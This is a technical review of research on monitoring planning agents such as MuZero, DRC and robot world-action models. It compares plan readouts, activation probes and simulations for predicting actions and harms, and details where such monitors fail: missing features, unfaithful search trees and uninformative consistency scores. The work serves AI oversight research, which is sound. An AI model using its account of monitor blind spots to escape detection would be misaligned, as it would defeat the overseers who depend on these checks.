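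The extra loss was not enough for a small model. When Chung and colleagues cut the width of its recurrent layers from 128 channels to 32, the blue tile disappeared and a box passed through a wall in the predicted images they show. A program that checked those images for an agent on a blue tile would never raise an alarm, even if the agent followed its plan exactly.

Stuck boxes are less likely to disappear in this way because they reduce the agent's reward, so even MuZero's training tends to make its model represent them. The risk is greatest for harms that don't affect the reward. Those harms don't lower the value estimate either, so two of the planner's readouts can miss them at the same time.

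Sometimes the sensors don't supply the information the system needs. Kim and colleagues had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the system had to lift the pan before the wax rose above 72 °C. They trained one world model on camera images and another on both camera and thermal images. The system with thermal images lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while the camera-only system failed 85% of the time. This problem would have been hard to spot with a routine accuracy test. A linear probe on the encoded camera images correctly classified 87% of held-out moments as safe or overheated, but most moments were safe. When the researchers gave the two classes equal weight, the probe's accuracy was only 63%.

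In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice, so the camera could show a spill but gave little sign beforehand that one would happen. Once rice had spilled, a probe on the camera images recognised this with 99% accuracy. But over 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake for only one sequence. A predicate can be nearly perfect on present states and still fail to warn of harm, because the world model cannot predict the state that would trigger it.

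Missing information also leads to false alarms. If a safe state and an unsafe one have the same latent state, any predicate gives the same result for both. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure this effect. They group similar latent states and actions into cells, and define the overlap as the share of safe cases whose cell also contains an unsafe case. To catch every unsafe case in the data, a monitor that gives one answer per cell must raise an alarm for every cell that contains one. Its false positive rate on that data is then at least as high as the overlap. If 150 out of 1,000 safe cases share a cell with an unsafe one, the rate is at least 15%. A classifier that uses the latent states directly can distinguish between cases in the same cell, but not if their latent states and actions are identical.

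Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of building the classifier for a robot that navigates by camera: training it on top of an unchanged world model, adding the safety labels to the world model's own training, and training a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap, and with the same limit on missed hazards, its classifier rejected the fewest safe actions. Because this encoder reads the camera image directly, it can keep details that the camera captures but the world model discards. All three classifiers judge the present situation and the next proposed action, so the experiment doesn't show how they would compare with a predicate applied to the later steps of a plan.

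## Which predicts an agent's next moves better, its plan or its activations?

Chung and colleagues found in 2024 that an agent's plan improved predictions of its behaviour in Sokoban much more than its activations did. Running the agent inside a separate model of the game worked better than either, as long as the model was accurate. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment.

### How the comparison worked

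The researchers trained three agents of each of four kinds (MuZero, Thinker, DRC and IMPALA), using different random starting points. Each agent trained on 25 million Sokoban transitions, where a transition is one step of the game, with its state, action and reward. The researchers then recorded up to 50,000 transitions of each trained agent's play and used them to train a predictor, a second neural network that forecasts what the agent will do. They tested the predictor on 10,000 further transitions from other levels.

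One target was the agent's next five actions, and a forecast counted as correct only if it got all five right in order. The other target was whether the agent would stand on the blue tile within five steps.

Every predictor received the current board and the action that the agent was about to take. A predictor with only these two inputs served as the baseline. The researchers then added something from inside the agent:

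| Agent | Extra input | Gain on the next five actions | Gain on the blue tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | the most-visited rollout | large | large |
| Thinker | all rollouts and the summary of the search tree | large | large |
| DRC | the network's memory at every tick | moderate | none |
| IMPALA | the last convolutional layer | moderate | none |

IMPALA's last convolutional layer was chosen as a compromise, because earlier layers may still be processing the picture and later ones may contain only what the network needs for the current move.

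These predictors differ from the linear probes that Bush and colleagues fitted to DRC. Each one passes its inputs through several layers of its own, so it can compute a good deal that isn't explicit in them. But it is given no information about what a plan might look like, so it has to learn from at most 50,000 examples how a DRC network's memory relates to the next five moves.

### Why plans helped more

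With 50,000 training transitions, the predictor for MuZero got all five actions right 40% of the time from the board and current action alone, and 87% of the time when it also had the plan. If errors on the five actions were independent, accuracy per action would be about 83% and 97%. Thinker's plans brought a similar gain.

A gain of this kind is easy to explain. A rollout already lists actions, so the predictor mainly has to learn when the agent will depart from the list. Chung and colleagues point out that explicit planners tend to follow their plans, MuZero by design and Thinker because it has learned to.

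Chung and colleagues give two possible reasons why activations helped for DRC and IMPALA. The activations may contain a plan, or they may describe the present board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw picture. IMPALA is assumed not to plan, so its gain probably comes from the easier description, and some of DRC's gain may too. In their conference slides, Chung and colleagues call IMPALA's improvement "minimal" rather than moderate, which would mean that more of DRC's gain could come from a plan. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The later evidence that DRC has a plan comes from the probing and editing experiments.

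The choice of target also favoured the explicit planners, because predicting the next five actions in order requires information that DRC's map of arrows lacks. The linear probes that Bush and colleagues trained to predict future actions had the same difficulty.

### The tile that made no difference to the agent

Activations did not improve predictions about the blue tile for either DRC or IMPALA. Chung and colleagues suggest that the agents may leave the tile out of their internal representation because it doesn't affect the reward. The world models in MuZero and Thinker did represent it, because of the extra loss on the predicted picture. The researchers regard this as an advantage of explicit planning, since developers can make a world model represent features that don't affect the reward.

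One of their side experiments supports this explanation. When they gave the predictor the outputs of all three of IMPALA's main blocks of layers instead of just the last, its predictions about the tile improved slightly. The earlier blocks probably encode information about the tile that the network later discards.

But a missing tile can't be the whole explanation, because every predictor also received the current board, which showed the tile. If the activations reveal the agent's route, a predictor could in principle combine that route with the tile's position on the board. Perhaps the activations revealed too little about the route, or perhaps 50,000 examples were too few to learn how to combine the two. MuZero's predictor had an easier task, because the rollout it received included pictures of the character's predicted positions.

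A probe for a specific concept might have done better. The approach-direction probe that Bush and colleagues fitted to DRC predicts, for each square, whether the agent will step onto it again. A monitor could locate the blue tile and look up the prediction for its square, even if the network doesn't represent the colour blue. It would still have to determine whether the agent will arrive within five steps or much later. Nobody has tried this on the agents from the 2024 experiment, so that experiment's result for activations covers only one general-purpose way of reading them.

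Developers can also train an opaque agent to represent more than its reward requires. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied recurrent agents that had no planner and searched for food and water in a large grid world while avoiding predators. Some of these agents also had to output their current position relative to where they started. A linear decoder could use the activations of such an agent to predict its position better than chance up to 50–100 steps ahead. When the researchers removed the position task from training, the decoder did no better than chance.

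This is weaker evidence of a plan than it may seem, because the chance baseline used only the agent's average distance per step. An agent near the edge of the world will usually move inward, so a decoder with only the agent's current position can beat that baseline. But the comparison does show that an extra training task can put information into activations where a monitor can read it. Developers must choose that task before training, just as Chung and colleagues had to add the picture loss to their world models.

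### Simulating the agent

The third method simulates the agent's next moves, so it needs neither a plan nor an interpretation of the activations. Alongside each DRC and IMPALA agent, Chung and colleagues trained a separate world model that the agent never used. To make a forecast, they gave the world model the current board and the agent's chosen action, and it predicted the next board. They fed that board to the agent's policy to get the next action, and repeated the process until they had a five-step rollout. The predictor received this rollout as its extra input.

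The resulting forecasts for DRC and IMPALA were better than those made from MuZero's and Thinker's plans, for both the actions and the blue tile. The agents behaved almost exactly the same in the world model as in the real game because the two were so close. In their slides, Chung and colleagues compare reading an agent's inner state to recording an animal's neural activity, and the simulation method to putting the animal in an artificial environment and watching what it does.

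Simulating the agent has an advantage over any plan readout because the simulation includes the agent's later changes to its plan. MuZero's next search may change its plan, for example, which probably accounts for some of the 13% of cases that its predictor got wrong. If DRC would drop its planned route on the third move, the simulated DRC should drop it too, provided that the predicted boards are accurate and the simulation starts with a copy of DRC's current memory.

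This result also weakens the case for building a planner into an agent just to make it predictable, because an engineer can add a simulator to an existing network. The opaque agents also took less time to train in this experiment. DRC took about two days on one graphics processor and IMPALA about one, including the separate world model, while MuZero took about seven and Thinker three.

However, the method requires a monitor that can run the agent's policy, not just observe it, and a world model that produces the kind of input the policy normally receives. For Sokoban that input is a small picture of the board, but for a self-driving car it would be realistic camera images, and Chung and colleagues doubt that the method would suit such cases. If an agent samples its actions from a distribution, the monitor would also need many simulated runs rather than one. The researchers needed only one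 because their world model was deterministic and they had every agent take its most probable action.

The researchers did not simulate MuZero or Thinker. These explicit planners run their own search at every simulated step, so the world model would have had to predict ten steps ahead instead of five, and the researchers wanted all the world models to predict the same number of steps. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether simulating MuZero would predict its behaviour better than its own plan does.

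### What happens when the world model is poor

Since plans and simulations both depend on a world model, Chung and colleagues tried three ways of making it worse:

- **A small model.** They used the narrower world model whose predicted pictures lacked the blue tile.
- **Random failures.** They replaced the agent's action with "do nothing" 25% of the time. The deterministic world model couldn't represent this, and the character gradually faded from its predicted pictures.
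- **A hidden position.** They displayed the character at a random position within one step of its true one. The world model, which sees only the current picture, left the character out of its predictions altogether.

Predictions of the next five actions generally lost less accuracy when based on MuZero's or Thinker's plans than when based on simulations of DRC or IMPALA. The researchers think this is because a planner can make a workable plan without predicting the boards correctly. MuZero's search, for example, relies on predicted rewards and values. A simulated DRC agent has to act on the predicted boards, and if these look unlike anything it saw in training, it may behave in ways it never would in the real game. The planners, unlike DRC and IMPALA, had also trained with the poor world models and could adapt to them.

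For the blue tile, neither method was consistently more robust, probably because the tile or the character was often missing from the predicted boards. An engineer with a better model of the environment could run the planned actions through that model instead.

These three tests are less conclusive than the main experiment. Each test used only one trained agent of each kind, with three predictors per agent. Two of the tests also change the game. With random failures, at least one action is replaced in about 76% (1 − 0.75⁵) of five-step stretches. No monitor can predict these replacements, so some of the lost accuracy comes from the game rather than the monitor. The small-model test leaves the game unchanged, but MuZero and Thinker have to plan with the worse model, so the test changes the agents as well as the monitor's information about them.

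### How much the experiment settles

The main result compares one agent's plan with another agent's activations. Chung and colleagues did not train a predictor on the activations of MuZero's own networks, so they can't say how much of the difference comes from the kind of information and how much from the agents. Giving each agent its own baseline helps, but some agents may still be easier to predict than others. If an agent is already easy to predict from the board, there is also less room to improve the prediction.

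The DRC agents may also have been undertrained. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, measured how much extra computation before the first move helps a DRC network at different stages of training, and found that planning emerges within 70 million steps. Chung and colleagues stopped training at 25 million. Their agents may have been planning by then, but perhaps less well than the network whose box movements a probe predicted with over 90% accuracy up to 50 steps ahead.

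The forecasts covered only five steps in one game. The blue tile is an unusual stand-in for harm, because it doesn't affect the agent's reward. Activations may give better warning of harms that reduce the reward, such as getting a box stuck. No agent in the experiment had an incentive to mislead the predictor.

The researchers also did not test an alarm. They scored the blue-tile forecasts by F1 and did not report how many false alarms a monitor would raise at different thresholds, so an operator can't use these results to choose a threshold.

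### Later tests with robots

Robotics researchers have since run policies inside learned world models on a larger scale, mainly to evaluate the policies before deployment. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) ran robot policies in a video-generating model and used a vision-language model to judge whether they succeeded. The simulated results preserved the ranking of the policies. The video model reproduced the robot arm's movements well but had trouble with the objects the arm touched.

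A ranking can be correct even if the simulated robot fails in different ways from the real one. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely failures matched for seven world models. In the largest experiment, the researchers ran five policies on 20 two-armed tasks in a conventional simulator, then ran the same policies from matching starting conditions in each world model. They sorted failures into planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. The world models' rates for each kind of failure were off by an average of 15.9 percentage points in the best case and 33.5 in the worst. When the researchers ran the conventional simulator a second time, the difference was 6.1 points.

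These errors are serious for a monitor, which has to be right about individual runs. If a world model is off by 16 points on how often a failure occurs, it must be wrong about that failure in at least 16% of runs. The models were also poor at detecting when a small change in the scene would make a policy fail. Zhang and colleagues selected 60 pairs of similar scenes with very different success rates, and the world model understated the difference in 95.2% of the comparisons. In one pair, turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to zero. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points.

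These results suggest that the near-perfect world model in the Sokoban experiment was a favourable case. They don't show that short simulations would fail as badly, because these were complete tasks, in which errors have much longer to build up than in a five-step forecast. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes world-model predictions that remain unreliable for language-model agents too.

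Other researchers predict the consequences of a robot's proposed actions without simulating its later decisions. Many robot policies output a chunk, a short list of actions to carry out before the policy receives a new observation. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained an external model that takes the camera image and the chunk and predicts a compact list of numbers representing the scene after those actions. A classifier then scores that prediction for signs of failure.

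They compared this method with SAFE, a pair of classifiers that read a policy's internal activations, on the same robot policies, so differences between agents don't affect the comparison. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. For a policy called OpenVLA, the predicted consequences scored 0.764 and the better SAFE classifier 0.687. For another policy, π₀, the activations scored higher, at 0.871 compared with 0.831 for the predicted consequences. Activations may have done comparatively well here because a robot policy's training gives it reason to represent failure at the task, which wasn't true of the blue tile.

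## Does a search tree show why the agent acted, and is what it predicts true?

Plans helped Chung and colleagues predict what MuZero and Thinker would do. But a plan that predicts an action may not be the reason for it, and even if it is, the future it describes may never happen. Faithfulness is the degree to which a plan readout reflects what determines the agent's action. For an agent that searches, it can mean three separate things: that the tree determines the next action, that the agent will carry out the rest of the plan, or that the predicted states and values are correct.

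A tree can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a Sokoban agent pushes left because that move has the most visits, then drops the rest of its plan one move later. Suppose also that the plan was based on a predicted board where a box had slid through a wall. The tree determined the push but was wrong about the later moves and the board. It would still be adequate for a monitor that only predicts the next push, but checking for a stuck box ten moves ahead requires the agent to follow its plan and the world model to predict the board correctly.

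### When the policy prior outweighs the search

MuZero picks its action from the visit counts at the root, so we know without an experiment that it uses its tree. Bush and colleagues had to edit activations to show that DRC uses its internal plan. But MuZero's visit counts depend on a policy prior and value estimates that come from an opaque network. The tree in the earlier example records that 62 of 100 simulations began with "push left". It doesn't show why the network gave that move a prior probability of 0.5, or why it valued the positions that followed at 0.70.

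The prior can override the search's value estimates. Suppose that in the same example the search finds the stuck box and the estimate for "push left" drops from 0.70 to 0.65, while "push up" stays at 0.68. If the estimates then hold steady, the selection formula settles at about 51 visits for "push left" and 40 for "push up", so the agent still pushes left even though "push up" has the higher estimate. The estimate for "push left" would have to fall below about 0.63 to change the choice. The prior counts for less as the search grows, so with 800 simulations instead of 100, "push up" would win by roughly 435 visits to 330. A monitor should therefore record the value estimates next to the visit counts. If the move with the most visits doesn't have the highest estimate, the prior probably determined the choice.

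Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, intervened on the prior directly. They trained AlphaZero agents to play Gomoku (five in a row) and Go, and added a rule-based module that could restrict the first move of every simulation to moves that deal with an urgent threat. They switched the module on or off separately in training and in testing. For agents trained with the module, turning it on in testing raised the share of correct defences from 26.3% to 100% in Gomoku and from 33.8% to 99.6% in Go, with the network's weights unchanged. The module left the search little else to choose, so the results with it off in testing are more informative. Agents trained without it then defended correctly in only 13.8% of Gomoku positions and 0.6% of Go positions, compared with 26.3% and 33.8% for agents trained with it, so training had moved part of the module's behaviour into the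 weights.

All these agents still ran an ordinary search of 32 simulations and played the most-visited move. Someone who looked only at the visit counts would see a defensive move with many visits, but couldn't tell whether the preference came from the network or from a rule outside it.

### Playing without the search

If the prior matters so much, an agent might manage without the search. We have good reason to expect this of MuZero, because its training adjusts the prior to match the visit counts. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) describes this as expert iteration, in which the search produces a better policy than the network alone and the network learns to imitate it. By the end of training, the prior may contain most of what the search would have found. Schrittwieser and colleagues saw signs of this in 2019 in Atari games. MuZero played them well with a single simulation, which amounts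 to following the prior, and its scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations. In Go, however, longer searches kept improving its play.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured the effect on eight tasks. They trained MuZero with search as usual, then tested it without search by sampling actions from the prior. The last column of the table gives the score without search, where 0 is an untrained network and 100 is full MuZero.

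| Task | With search | Without search | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | 620 | 203 | 33 |
| Go on a 9 × 9 board (games won) | 72% | 40% | 56 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 788 | 692 | 88 |
| Sokoban (levels solved) | 97% | 85% | 88 |
| Ms. Pacman | 45,347 | 41,960 | 93 |
| Cheetah (running) | 886 | 840 | 95 |
| Minipacman | 310 | 300 | 97 |
| Hero | 29,917 | 29,970 | 100 |

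The median over all the runs was 90.3. When Hamrick and colleagues varied only the number of simulations in trained agents, on every task except Go, search added 7.4 percentage points. They concluded that search is mainly useful during training, and that in many standard environments it may not justify the computation afterwards.

In most of these tasks, then, search at decision time usually has little effect on which move the agent chooses. A monitor that reads the tree as the agent's reasoning will often be reading a justification for a move the prior already favoured. The tree may also omit moves the agent avoids. If the prior gives "push left", which would get the box stuck in a corner, a probability of 0.01, the search may never try it. The agent avoids the corner, but the tree contains no stuck box to show that it considered the corner and rejected it.

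I would not conclude from the averages that the tree is irrelevant to safety, though.

The Sokoban agents failed 3% of levels with search and 15% without it, so search prevented most of the failures, which are the cases a monitor is meant to catch. Some of the extra failures may have been due to chance, because the agents without search sampled their moves from the prior, and one unlucky push in Sokoban can make a level unsolvable.

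In other studies, how much search helped depended on the task. A study by He and colleagues found that search did substantially better than sampling from the prior throughout training in all three of its environments. In *AlphaDefect*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to play the card game Slay the Spire 2. The networks won 62–77% of runs, depending on the character, when they always took the most probable action, and 68–80% when they used search in the hardest fights. For three of the six characters, the search ran only in the two fights that end the game, so there is no tree to read for most of those characters' decisions.

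### The part of the plan that the agent may drop

MuZero searches again after every move, so the corner push that triggered an alarm may not be in the next plan. The new search runs all its simulations from a position that got only a share of the previous search's simulations, so it can find a better move.

How often the agent departs from its plan is easy to measure but seldom reported. The 87% accuracy that Chung and colleagues reached with MuZero's plans doesn't measure this, because their predictor had learned from examples when the agent departs from its plan. An engineer could measure it by saving each preferred rollout and comparing it with the agent's later actions, one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. This needs no labels and no access to the network. The resulting curve would show how far ahead a plan-based alarm can look before most of the moves it flags are ones the agent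 won't make.

A designer can also make part of the plan binding. *Finding the Time to Think* deals with environments that keep changing while the agent thinks. Its agent has already committed to its next few actions, so the search first simulates those actions to reach the state in which the newly planned action will take effect. A monitor could treat the committed actions as settled. But the method relies on an exact simulator, and an agent that has committed to a bad action can't use the next observation to avoid it.

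### Why a useful model need not depict the world

MuZero's training rewards correct predictions of rewards, values and policies, and a model can get these right while getting the world wrong. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea an exact form. It starts from the Bellman update, which computes the value of a state from the reward and the value of the state that follows:

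(T v)(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

Here A is the action the policy chooses, S′ is the next state, v is any function that assigns a number to each state, and E is the average over the possible outcomes. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose that "push left" leaves a box stuck in the top corner, but the model predicts a box stuck in the bottom corner. Both boards are hopeless, so the value function gives each 0.1, and neither brings any reward. The update is the same for both boards, so the error makes no difference to planning. But a predicate that checks the predicted board for a box in the top corner would miss the harm, and one that checks the bottom corner would raise a false alarm.

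Adding policies and functions to the sets rules out more false models. If the sets contain every policy and every function, only a perfect model qualifies. Smaller sets can leave much of the model undetermined. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, 360 independent numbers specify the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Grimm and colleagues give a bound under which four policies and five value functions, all suitably independent, can leave as many as 200 of these numbers open. They regard this freedom as an advantage, since a small network can use its capacity on what matters for the task. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise describes such models as ignoring aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

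An engineer could also use the definition to remedy this for a monitor, by making one of the functions v an indicator of the harm, equal to 1 if a box is in the top corner and 0 otherwise. A model that gets the rewards and this update right must also predict the correct probability of that harm one step ahead. The engineer has to choose the harm before training, whereas the picture loss that Chung and colleagues added covers anything visible on the board.

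Guei and colleagues decoded a Gomoku search tree in which a predicted board is impossible but its value estimate is correct. One branch continues after Black has won, and White then completes five in a row as well, which the rules don't allow. The value estimate still favours Black. A monitor that scanned the predicted boards for a win by White would have found this false one. Across 500 games, the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game.

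### Where the predictions go wrong

He et al. tested whether MuZero achieves even value equivalence. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. From many states, they compared the discounted reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward those actions earned.

For the agent's own behaviour, the model's errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily up to the longest ones tested, which were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. Training had unrolled the model for the same numbers of steps, so it was inaccurate even within its training range and for the policy that had supplied its data. The researchers then tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two. Errors were larger for sequences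 the agent was less likely to choose.

That pattern is a problem for anyone monitoring an agent for rare mistakes. A competent Sokoban agent rarely pushes a box into a corner, so the branches that lead there are probably among those its model predicts least accurately.

The prior partly hides the learned model's errors. To make the result depend on the model, He and colleagues replaced the prior with a uniform one, which treats all actions alike, and replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts. Search with the learned model then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than the same search with the true rules. In Cart Pole, they also confirmed that the prior steers simulations towards actions whose values the model predicts more accurately, so the prior does more than save time.

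The value network can be unreliable as well as the model. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search that ignores the prior, tries all actions in turn and picks the one with the highest value. Performance collapsed even when they supplied a perfect simulator. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each of the five actions once, and the agent did far worse than when it followed the prior. The value network had evidently learned little about positions the agent rarely reaches. If an engineer widened the search so that the monitor could look for dangers the agent had ignored, the extra branches would have the least reliable predictions.

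### Good play from wrong predictions

MuZero plays far better than these errors would suggest, and Guei and colleagues set out to explain why. Their main tool was the decoder. These are the playing strengths behind their finding that decoders do little harm:

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go, 9 × 9 (Elo) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout (score) | 359 | 383 |
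| Ms. Pacman (score) | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong (score) | 19.7 | 20.1 |

On the Elo rating scale, a lead of 89 points means winning about 62% of games. That lead shouldn't be credited to the decoder, because the Go rating ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend when Guei and colleagues varied the weights of the extra training losses. Hamrick and colleagues had also found that training MuZero to reconstruct its observations left the role of search much the same. Making states readable therefore seems to do little harm to performance, but it doesn't make the agent's choices depend more on the tree.

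During training, the model predicted five steps ahead. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed recognisable well beyond that, though they were blurred after 20 steps. In the Atari games, the predictions stayed close to the real game when the model started from a real screen five steps earlier, but drifted away from it when the model ran on from the start of the game. The predictions were worst for small moving objects. Some of the blur may come from the decoder, which was also trained on no more than five predicted steps. The limit matters either way, because with 400 simulations the trees in Go and Gomoku were about 15 moves deep on average, so roughly two thirds of such a path lies beyond the five steps used in training.

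The explanation that Guei and colleagues offer for the good play is averaging. The search scores an action by the mean of many estimates, each of which is the true value μ plus some error δ:

mean = μ + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n

Errors of +0.4, −0.3, +0.2 and −0.3 average to zero, although every estimate is wrong. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 steps were much more accurate than single predictions. In Pong, averaging made no difference, apparently because most errors had the same sign, but the errors stayed within limits. An error that affects all actions equally also leaves their ranking unchanged.

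Averaging over more simulations does not always improve performance. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Hamrick and colleagues found a median loss of 4.7 percentage points when they raised the budget from the agents' usual 10–50 simulations to 625.

The value at the root is a mean over the whole search tree, so errors in individual predictions can average out. An alarm on predicted states lacks this protection because it checks one board at a time, and a single misplaced box can trigger a false alarm or prevent a real one. Strong play is therefore poor evidence that the boards in the tree are right. The root value is probably the most trustworthy number a monitor can take from MuZero, but it is also the least specific about what might go wrong.

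### Testing a particular agent

Most of these studies compare scores or average errors, whereas an operator needs to know about individual decisions by one agent. The easiest test is to remove the search and see whether the action changes, by comparing the prior's most probable action with the one the search chose in each recorded state. An engineer can also measure how far the search moved the probabilities, using the total variation distance that He and colleagues applied to MuZero. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the prior and the visit shares. In the worked tree, the prior was 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the visit shares were 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08, so the distance is 0.12. The search shifted 12% of the probability without changing the top action. For that decision, a probe on the network that produces the prior might reveal more than the tree does.

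Agreement measured across all states would be weak evidence of agreement in the dangerous ones. The engineer should report it separately for the moves just before a box got stuck, because the search may matter much more or much less there than usual.

To find out whether a branch influenced the choice, she has to alter it. Suppose the preferred rollout leads through a state with a stuck box. She blocks that branch, runs the search again with the same random numbers, and checks whether the agent still pushes left. If it does, the branch was not needed for the choice. As a control, she blocks a branch elsewhere in the tree with about as many visits, since removing any large branch may disturb the visit counts. She can also leave the branch in place and lower the value of the stuck position. If a small reduction changes the action, the agent pushed left because its value network rated a hopeless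 position too highly. If even a large reduction doesn't, the prior was probably responsible. Li and colleagues ran a similar test, but they altered the options at the root rather than a predicted outcome further down.

To check a prediction, the engineer saves the predicted state for ten moves ahead, waits until the agent has made the planned moves, and compares the predicate's answer on the predicted state with its answer on the real board. This works only for branches the agent follows. To check a branch it rejected, she needs a simulator or a way to restart the environment from a saved state, which is easy in Sokoban but rarely possible in a warehouse with real boxes.

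## Do robots and language agents carry out the plans they produce?

In MuZero, a few lines of code link the plan to the action by choosing the move from the search's visit counts. Many newer agents have no such code. One network generates both the actions and the plan, which may be an imagined video, a written explanation or a list of steps. If the network was trained on examples in which plans and actions matched, the plans and actions it generates will usually match too, but nothing forces the action to follow from the plan.

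The difference matters most when the plan shows something going wrong. MuZero's search can reject a push if it finds that the push would leave a box stuck. A network that imitates examples could generate a video of a box sliding into a corner, along with the push that sends it there, and then make that push, because no part of the system evaluates the video. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between controllers that use a predicted future as a step towards imitating behaviour and those that use predictions to compare actions. For controllers that imitate, only experiments can show whether the plan determines the action, whether the agent carries out the plan and whether the plan's predictions come true.

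### Robots that imagine a video

A world-action model is a robot policy that predicts future camera images along with the robot's next actions. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, distinguish two designs. A joint-prediction model generates the images and the actions at the same time. An inverse-dynamics model generates the images first, then infers which actions would bring them about:

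p(images, actions | past) = p(images | past) · p(actions | images, past)

An inverse-dynamics model therefore computes its actions from the images it generates. A joint-prediction model produces both images and actions from shared internal representations, so its design doesn't show whether the images influence the actions.

Some world-action models learn to predict video during training but skip that step at run time to save computation, so a monitor has no predicted video to read. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) names Fast-WAM as an example, and its experiments needed a modified interface to obtain imagined futures from it.

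Ruan and colleagues measured how often imagined futures come true. The robot carries out the actions it generated, and a program compares the predicted image with the one the camera then records. The resulting score, which they call action-state consistency, is

c = exp(−α · d)

where d is the mean squared difference between the two images in the model's latent space and α is 0.1. A perfect prediction scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the difference grows. Some tasks are harder to predict than others, so the researchers expressed each episode's score relative to other episodes of the same task.

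Ruan and colleagues tested a joint-prediction model, Cosmos-Policy, on simulated kitchen tasks and an inverse-dynamics model, LingBot-VA, on simulated two-armed tasks. Successful episodes were more consistent than failed ones, by 0.76 standard deviations for Cosmos-Policy and 0.99 for LingBot-VA. A classifier using only this consistency score reached an AUROC of 0.77 for Cosmos-Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA. These AUROCs overstate how well the score would detect failures in practice, because they were computed only for tasks in which successes had a higher average score than failures. An operator can't select tasks that way without already knowing which episodes fail.

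In the tasks that Ruan and colleagues left out, failed episodes scored at least as high for consistency as successful ones. When the robot failed to turn on a tap, for example, it had typically got stuck or stopped as if it had finished. The model went on predicting an almost motionless scene, and the predictions were correct because nothing moved. Ruan and colleagues call this background collapse. They also found that consistency tended to be higher when the scene changed less over a prediction (correlation −0.47 for Cosmos-Policy and −0.35 for LingBot-VA). A monitor should therefore measure motion as well, and give little weight to a high score from a robot that is barely moving.

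Background collapse is an extreme case of a more general limitation. The score measures how accurately the model predicts what will happen, so a model that correctly predicts that the robot will drop a cup gets a high score.

The score also comes too late to prevent the action it is based on, since the robot has to move before the camera can record the result. To get an earlier signal, Ruan and colleagues had the model generate eight possible futures, averaged them, and chose the actions whose future was closest to the average. Success on the kitchen tasks rose from 66.6% to 67.3%, a gain of about eight episodes out of 1,200 that could easily be chance. On the two-armed tasks it rose from 90.2% to 93.0%. In the kitchen simulator, they also tried all eight options, resetting the scene each time, and picked the most consistent one, but even this raised success only to 68.0%.

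The imagined images may contain more useful information than this selection rule extracts. In *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026), a linear probe on the model's representation of the imagined future predicted the outcome about as well as the same probe on the real future, although the test could only rule out differences larger than 0.15. This probe on the model's plan was the most informative readout in the experiment. The model's own value estimate was less useful for choosing between actions. Its training had mostly taught it to tell good situations from bad ones, which helps little in picking the better of two actions in the same situation.

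### Checking the imagined future against the camera

*Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026) reports that most systems stop using the imagined future once they have the actions. It names one exception, a verifier that Wang, Zhang and colleagues built in *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) to decide when a robot should abandon its plan.

The robot generates up to 64 actions at a time. If it carries out all of them before planning again, a slipped grip early on can ruin the rest. If it plans again after every few actions, it can correct such errors, but it spends much of its time waiting for the model. The verifier is a small network that checks the plan while the robot is moving. It receives the latest camera image, the images the model predicted for just before and after that moment, the next planned actions and the model's encoding of the instruction.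 It outputs a score between 0 and 1, and if the score is below 0.5, the robot drops the remaining actions and plans again. A check takes 0.015 seconds, because the system has stored the model's predictions and has to process only one new image.

Like a probe, the verifier needs labelled examples. Wang and colleagues took good examples from demonstrations and successful runs, and bad ones from failed runs. They made more bad examples by corrupting demonstrations, for instance by swapping actions or reversing gripper commands.

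They then tried six tasks on a real two-armed robot, including stacking bowls and clearing a table:

| When the robot plans again | Success | Calls to the model | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every 16 actions | 65.83% | 25.44 | 84 s |
| After every 64 actions | 61.67% | 6.38 | 39 s |
| When the verifier's score is low, or after 64 actions | 75.00% | 6.60 | 41 s |

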